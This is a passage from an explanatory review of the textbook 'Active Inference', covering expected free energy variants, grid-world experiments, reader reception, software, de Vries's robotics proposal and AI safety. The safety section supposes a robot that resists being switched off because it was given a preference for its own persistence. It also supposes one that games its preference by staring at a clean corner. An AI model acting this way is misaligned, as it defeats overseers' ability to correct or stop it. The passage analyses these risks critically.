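Millidge and colleagues proposed a replacement, the KL divergence of the future the agent predicts from the future it prefers. It rewards information and becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation arrives. One weakness is that, with flat preferences, it gives looking a score of 0 but would give the same score to tossing a coin unrelated to the state, whereas G gives the toss a poor score of 0.693. The team did not argue against using G in practice, and left open which quantity, if any, the free energy principle requires.

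### Putting the information-seeking into the model

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries kept variational free energy as the only quantity to minimise and changed the model by multiplying it by three "epistemic priors". These raise the probability of action sequences that leave many future states possible, of states that give clear observations, and of observations from which the agent can learn about unknown parameters of its world. The free energy of the enlarged model equals the average G, plus a penalty for changing beliefs and a constant. Their G also has a third term, novelty, which favours learning about the parameters.

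This answers Millidge's team only in part. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the priors to make G appear, rather than choosing priors an agent would plausibly hold beforehand. The priors also depend on the beliefs the agent is trying to work out, so the algorithm has to search for beliefs and priors that agree with each other. The result proves that an agent can plan with G by minimising a single free energy, but not that an agent that minimises free energy has to plan with G.

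Their experiments also dealt with a known flaw in treating planning as inference. An agent that assumes it will reach its goal tends to infer that it will be lucky. In 2024, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues published a correction for this. Nuijten's team compared agents with the epistemic priors, with only this planning correction, and with neither, along with two existing active inference planners. In the T-maze, a cue reveals which arm holds the reward. In the Reactivity Maze, actions can fail, and the agent can settle for a safe 0.33 or try for 1. In DoorKey, the agent sees only nine squares at a time and must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The table gives success rates.

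| Agent | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Planning correction only | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| Neither | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| Sophisticated Inference (plans over its future beliefs) | 100% | 94% | Could not run |
| Standard G planning with fixed sequences | 100% | 61% | Could not run |

The Reactivity Maze shows the espresso problem in practice. The planner with fixed sequences checked the cue in only 66% of episodes, because its plans could not include reacting to what it learned. In DoorKey, the priors did not affect success, because the agent saw the useful information as it moved around.

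Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, had already rewritten an earlier version of the priors as corrections to the entropies of the agent's beliefs. On this account, ordinary inference, planning and active inference all minimise the same free energy and differ only in the entropy terms they add. They acknowledge that the computing resources their algorithm needs grow with the square of the number of states, and that they can't yet interpret some of its parts.

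Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, then showed that the epistemic priors are not enough by themselves. They supply G but leave the optimism in place, so the full objective needs the planning correction as well:

F + the sum over time steps of [H(u | x′) + 2H(y | x, θ) − H(x | x′, u) − H(y | x)]

F is the free energy of the model with its preferences, and H(a | b) is the uncertainty that remains about a once b is known. The action is u, the state before it is x′, the state after it is x, the observation is y, and the unknown parameters are θ. The first entropy is the planning correction, and the other three come from the epistemic priors.

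The team tested the full method over 1,000 episodes in each of three grid worlds. In RockSample, the agent can check whether a rock is good before sampling it. The full method recovered 98.7% of the good rocks and earned an average reward of 4.01, while every other method went straight to the exit for a reward of 1. In Wumpus World, which has hidden pits and a monster, the full method succeeded in 40.7% of episodes, compared with 24.0% for the next best method. In Frozen Lake it succeeded in 95.9%, but an earlier algorithm from the same group, which had no novelty term, did about as well. Scanning in that world makes all later observations clearer, so an agent that only avoids ambiguity will also scan.

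The experiments did not compare the algorithm with a standard POMDP solver, which maximises expected reward over future beliefs and would also check a rock when doing so increases that reward. They also did not isolate the effect of the planning correction, because every method except the simplest baseline included it. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* acknowledges that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, needs a setting adjusted by hand for each environment, and handles only discrete states.

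These agents choose among a limited set of possible worlds whose rules they already know. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026) extended the method to agents that must learn what their observations mean or what their actions do. The usual shortcut treats beliefs about the parameters as independent of beliefs about states and observations, which makes the expected information gain zero. Waldeck avoided this by giving each future time step its own copy of the agent's current beliefs about the parameters.

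In one test, a short route to the goal ran through fog, where the agent could not tell its location, and a longer route was clear. The full planner reached the goal in 95.8 of 100 episodes on average, against 81.4 for a planner driven only by preferences and corrected for optimism. In another test, the agent could take a risky route or explore an unmapped detour. The full planner took the detour and reached the goal in all 300 episodes, while the preference-driven planner took the risky route every time and succeeded in about 146.

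Waldeck also removed the novelty terms and kept the penalty for ambiguity. In the fog maze, every unvisited square then looked maximally ambiguous, and the agent spent all 500 episodes bumping into the wall beside its starting point, much like the creature in the dark room. Waldeck notes that the full planner's advantage depends on conditions built into the tests: the agent has to survive its exploration, the unknown region has to be small, and knowing the model has to change which route is best.

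## 2022 to 2026: reviews of the book and its use by AI researchers

Academic journals seem to have published few reviews of the textbook. The psychologist Lundh, who warned readers about the technical meaning of "surprise", reviewed it in the *Journal for Person-Oriented Research* in 2026. He wanted to know what the theory could do for psychology.

### Lundh's hopes and doubts

Lundh thinks the "discrepancy between model and world" is the most useful to psychologists of the things organisms are said to minimise. People can reduce a discrepancy by changing their minds or by changing the world, and he finds the same pattern in older theories. In Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, for example, people who hold contradictory beliefs feel discomfort and revise either their beliefs or their behaviour. Lundh also applies the idea to discrepancies between two people's models. A placebo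 may work partly because a doctor persuades the patient to share a belief that the treatment will help. Lundh compares minimising expected free energy to a therapist's "not-knowing stance", which accepts some uncertainty now to understand the patient better later.

He labels these ideas speculation. They suggest that the theory's terms can describe much of clinical psychology, but he draws no prediction from them that Festinger or a placebo researcher could not already have made. To go further, someone would have to write a generative model of a patient and test it.

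Lundh questions the book's claim that a creature's model has an "optimism bias", meaning that the creature believes its preferred states are likely. The book applies the theory to bacteria as well as people, and he doubts that a single cell can hold beliefs about what is likely. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston could reply that a "belief" here is only a probability distribution that an observer can match to the cell's internal state. But then saying that a bacterium "believes" it will find food adds little to saying that it swims towards food.

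He also insists that values are not a kind of belief, and he welcomes a passage in chapter 3 that treats the fit between model and world as both descriptive and prescriptive. But in chapter 10, Parr and colleagues call the usual separation of probability from utility "somewhat superficial", because one can always rewrite a utility function as a prior belief. They cite the complete class theorems from statistics, according to which any pair of decisions and costs is optimal under some set of prior beliefs. For example, someone who sees a woman take an umbrella can't tell whether she expects rain or just hates getting wet.

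Putting both into the prior removes this ambiguity from the mathematics, but they are still different things. A weather forecast should change her expectation but not her dislike. The book's own discrete models keep this distinction by listing preferences separately from beliefs about the world.

Lundh's last complaint is that the book covers beliefs and preferences but says little about how people sort things into categories. His own 1983 theory describes mental structures in terms of all three. He compares the generative model to the "schema", a term that psychologists have used for decades and that, he says, never became more than a placeholder for something more precise. The apple and frog example supports his complaint, because the person in it starts with both categories. Chapter 10 discusses how a creature might learn the structure of its model, but as a goal for future research.

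### Other readers, and the publisher

On Goodreads, a public book-rating site, 111 people have rated *Active Inference*, and 84% of them gave it four or five stars. The 16 written reviews are more mixed. One reader who understood about a quarter of the book gave it four stars. Another would give five stars for the authors' care but about three for the experience of reading it once through.

Some of these readers raised the same objections as the specialists. A reviewer in 2023 noticed that the book represents an intention as a prior, so its equations don't distinguish desire from knowledge, and complained that the authors explain why this is useful but not why it is true. A reviewer in 2025 called expected free energy the book's only new idea and accused the authors of slipping it in "unmotivated". The idea predates the book, but Millidge's team had criticized its derivation on similar grounds.

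MIT Press' *Active Inference Book Post-Publication Corrections* is useful to anyone who builds models from the book. An early printing had "maximisation" of expected free energy instead of "minimisation" in one place, and a figure in chapter 3 had the wrong symbols in two of its equations.

Promotional material is a poor guide to the book's reception. Penguin's New Zealand site, which sells the book, has a section headed "Praise for Active Inference" that quotes a line from *Wired* comparing the free energy principle to Darwin's theory of natural selection. The quoted line is about the principle and Friston, and *Wired* published it in November 2018, more than three years before the book came out. VERSES AI's *Active Inference Book Review* (2024), a video about chapter 2, is not an independent review either, because Friston had a post at the company at the time.

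### Reading groups, software and companies

The free edition made the book easy to study in groups. The Active Inference Institute, which runs courses and livestreams on the theory, started a textbook group in May 2022, two months after publication. According to the institute's *September 2025 Newsletter*, an eighth group was finishing the book and a ninth had read five chapters.

In February 2023 a philosophy reading group jumped from chapter 2 to chapter 7, in the practical half of the book, to work through some simple models, according to the University of Barcelona's *Active Inference (III)* (2023). This skipped the argument from physics in chapter 3. Engineers now also have their own textbook, Sanjeev Namjoshi's *Fundamentals of Active Inference*, which Friston has endorsed as "an encyclopedic resource". The institute started a group on it in April 2026.

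The textbook's sample code is in Matlab, and one Goodreads reviewer expected this to cause trouble for hobbyists. Two free alternatives are pymdp and RxInfer. pymdp, written in Python, handles discrete models like those in chapter 7. Some of its developers presented version 1.0.0 on an Active Inference Institute livestream in spring 2026. RxInfer, written in Julia, is a more general tool for probabilistic inference. In its *February 2025 Newsletter*, the institute announced a partnership with the company Lazy Dynamics to promote RxInfer.

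Several of Friston's collaborators have also worked in companies. Rosalyn Moran of Stanhope AI in London and Maxwell Ramstead of Noumenal Labs in Dallas co-wrote the birthday tribute with Parr and other colleagues. *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2024) lists Friston's affiliations as University College London and the research lab of VERSES AI. But on 18 June 2026 VERSES AI (2026) announced that it was discontinuing its AI operations and looking for "strategic alternatives". This leaves active inference with one fewer commercial backer, but it is not a test of the theory, because companies give up products for many reasons.

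### Parr, Pezzulo and Friston on machine learning

The book has only a few pages on AI, most of them near the end of chapter 10. Parr and colleagues point out that machine learning already uses the mathematics of the low road. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate data such as images, trains on an objective equivalent to variational free energy. Machine learning researchers mostly care about how to learn a generative model, whereas the book is about how to act with one. Parr and colleagues suggest that machine learning could help active inference scale up to harder problems such as robot movement, where the model would have to be learned because it has too many dimensions to write by hand.

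They are more critical of machine learning's reliance on large amounts of data. Their example is a person who has never seen a road crossing and notices that pedestrians walk soon after the cars stop. This pattern is good enough for prediction, but the person could conclude from it that people walk because the cars stop. Someone who works out that there is a traffic light understands both events and can apply the rule in another city. They say that machine learning without causal models typically makes the first person's mistake, and they contrast its motto of "the bigger, the better" with their preference for simple models.

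Since then, bigger models have achieved far more than a reader of these pages would expect. The leading AI agents of late 2026 run on large language models, which developers train mainly by text prediction and reinforcement learning. Even de Vries, who wants engineers to adopt active inference, says such systems rival or exceed human experts at processing documents and writing code. He argues for using active inference in robots instead.

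### De Vries's proposal for robots

De Vries, an engineer at Eindhoven University of Technology, uses robot football as his example. The organisers of the RoboCup competition want a humanoid team to beat the human World Cup winners by the middle of this century. De Vries guesses that a team of toddlers would beat the current robot champions. He questions whether further work on control and learning algorithms is the most promising way to close such a large gap, and suggests that studying how brains produce such skills may be more fruitful.

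De Vries adopts the book's two roads and calls them complementary, but recommends the low road to engineers as the more direct route into the subject. His low road starts with the axioms of probability and doesn't require a brain, whereas the book's starts with a brain interpreting its senses. He puts Beck and Ramstead's derivation on the low road because it starts from a rule of inference rather than from physics. Apart from the two roads, he takes little from the book. His engineering comes from work on message passing, much of it by his own group, so his paper is better evidence of interest in the theory than of the textbook's influence.

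Message passing splits a generative model into small factors. In a football robot, one factor might describe how the ball moves, and another how the camera image depends on the ball's position. A factor graph represents each factor as a node and connects nodes that share a variable. Each node sends its neighbours a message summarising what it implies about their shared variable, and the robot combines these messages into a belief. In the "reactive" version that de Vries favours, a node recalculates only when an incoming message changes. A new camera image therefore affects the nearby part of the graph first, and the program does not have to update the whole model at once.

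He argues that this suits machines whose working conditions keep changing:

| What changes | Example | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A car has tens of milliseconds to judge the path of an oncoming vehicle | Act on the current beliefs when time runs out |
| Data | An object leaves a robot's field of view | Carry on without it, and update the rest of the graph |
| Power | A drone must track several targets on a falling battery | Send fewer messages or use cheaper approximations |
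| Surroundings | The number of nearby road users rises from 2 to 20 | Add to the graph as they appear |

A program that can stop at any moment will always have an answer, but the answer may be poor if the messages have not settled. De Vries acknowledges that performance depends on the graph, the order of updates and the approximations. He does not present a test against an ordinary robot controller with the same deadlines and battery, which would show whether the design helps.

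As an illustration, he describes a team of three robots, which he has not built or simulated. When the first intends to pass the ball, it signals to the second, which updates its beliefs and gets ready to receive it. A player that can't see the ball moves to get a better view before doing anything else. A conventional robot would use separate programs for vision, planning, movement and learning. In his design they all use the same kind of message, which should make them easier to fit together.

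De Vries also defends the theory against a rival proposal from Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, in which a controller switches between ways of learning according to signals such as novelty or prediction error. He objects that an agent can learn from a single number that it is uncertain but not what it is uncertain about, so it can't work out which action would help. This is a good argument for keeping a full set of beliefs, but a weaker one for active inference in particular because, as he accepts, some reinforcement learning methods do this too.

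He considers the theory sound but says that the engineering case "remains largely unvalidated", and that only small experiments support most of the advantages he describes. He calls RxInfer, which he helped develop, the most mature open-source tool for the job, but says that it still falls short of what engineers expect from production software.

### Experiments so far

The 2026 grid-world experiments described earlier are the sort of evidence he has in mind. Their environments are tiny by the standards of current AI. The experiments also test a planning formula that is older than the textbook, so the results are relevant to the theory the book teaches but provide little evidence about the book's own influence.

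A project at the Active Inference Institute is closer to de Vries's robots. Two interns, Harshil Shah and Satyaki Maitra, used RxInfer to build a drone pilot that works at several levels. It first rules out actions that don't suit the situation, then plans a route between waypoints. They tested it in AirSim, a flight simulator, and by September 2025 were moving it to a real quadcopter with a laser scanner and a depth camera. The institute described the early tests as positive, but its announcement included no success rates or comparison with a standard autopilot.

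### Could active inference make AI safer?

Chapter 10 discusses machine learning and robotics but does not mention safety, so the safety claims come from later writers. In the Active Inference Institute's *April 2026 Newsletter*, Shagor Rahman and Andrew Pashea describe their framework as a foundation for generally intelligent systems "aligned with human cultural values". They add that simulations could evaluate the framework, so the claim is untested for now. The institute's *March 2026 Newsletter* introduced Mahault Albarracin as a research fellow who plans a consortium of universities to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

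The book's models are easier to inspect than large neural networks. In the model of an espresso drinker, for example, a reader can see directly what the drinker wants, what day he thinks it is and how sure he is. Engineers have to infer a large neural network's goals from its behaviour or from patterns among its internal signals.

But a readable preference can still be a bad one. The book defines preferences over observations, so a cleaning robot that prefers to see a clean floor could satisfy itself by keeping its camera on the one clean corner. Its drive for information would push it to look elsewhere, but a strong enough preference would outweigh that drive. De Vries defines preferences over states of the world, which is safer, but the robot can still judge those states only by its own beliefs. The robot's stated uncertainty has a similar limit, because its model may leave out the true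 cause, as with the clockwork toy.

The harder problem is deciding where an artificial agent's preferences should come from. Parr and colleagues say that an organism's prior reflects what is valuable for it, or what has been valuable during its evolution. A robot has no evolutionary history, and if its designers followed the book's "high road" argument and gave it a preference for its own persistence, it would have a reason to resist being switched off.

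*The two conceptions of Active Inference*, a post on an AI safety forum, treats the book's low road as a design for building agents and its high road as a theory of what any agent must be like. It then equates the theory with instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. On this reading, the theory describes what makes agents dangerous as well as what makes them useful. The post adds that the theory in its most general form does not specify where preferences come from, and that engineers who care about this may do better with another design.

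De Vries thinks active inference has an advantage here over reinforcement learning. A reward function sits outside the agent's beliefs, so a standard agent can't evaluate whether its reward is the right one. In active inference, the preferences are part of the model, and the agent can learn them from experience. That might let a robot treat its owner's wishes as uncertain and learn them. However, de Vries says most of his discussion assumes that a human designer specifies the preferences, which is much the same task as writing a reward. If the robot learns them instead, someone has to make sure it learns the right ones.

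Safety researchers also disagree about whether the theory helps them understand existing AI systems. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* quotes a critic who is content to reason about feedback systems with ordinary intuitions and finds it "utterly unhelpful" to treat them as active inference. It argues that ordinary control theory suits systems that engineers design part by part, but becomes "very incomplete" for those that developers produce through training, such as language models. That may be true, but researchers who call a language model an active inference agent would still have to find its preferences inside the network.

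The same difficulty would return if active inference succeeded on a large scale. The espresso drinker's model is easy to interpret because a person wrote it and named every state. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston look to machine learning for models of harder problems, but if a neural network learned such a model, the states would be unlabelled.
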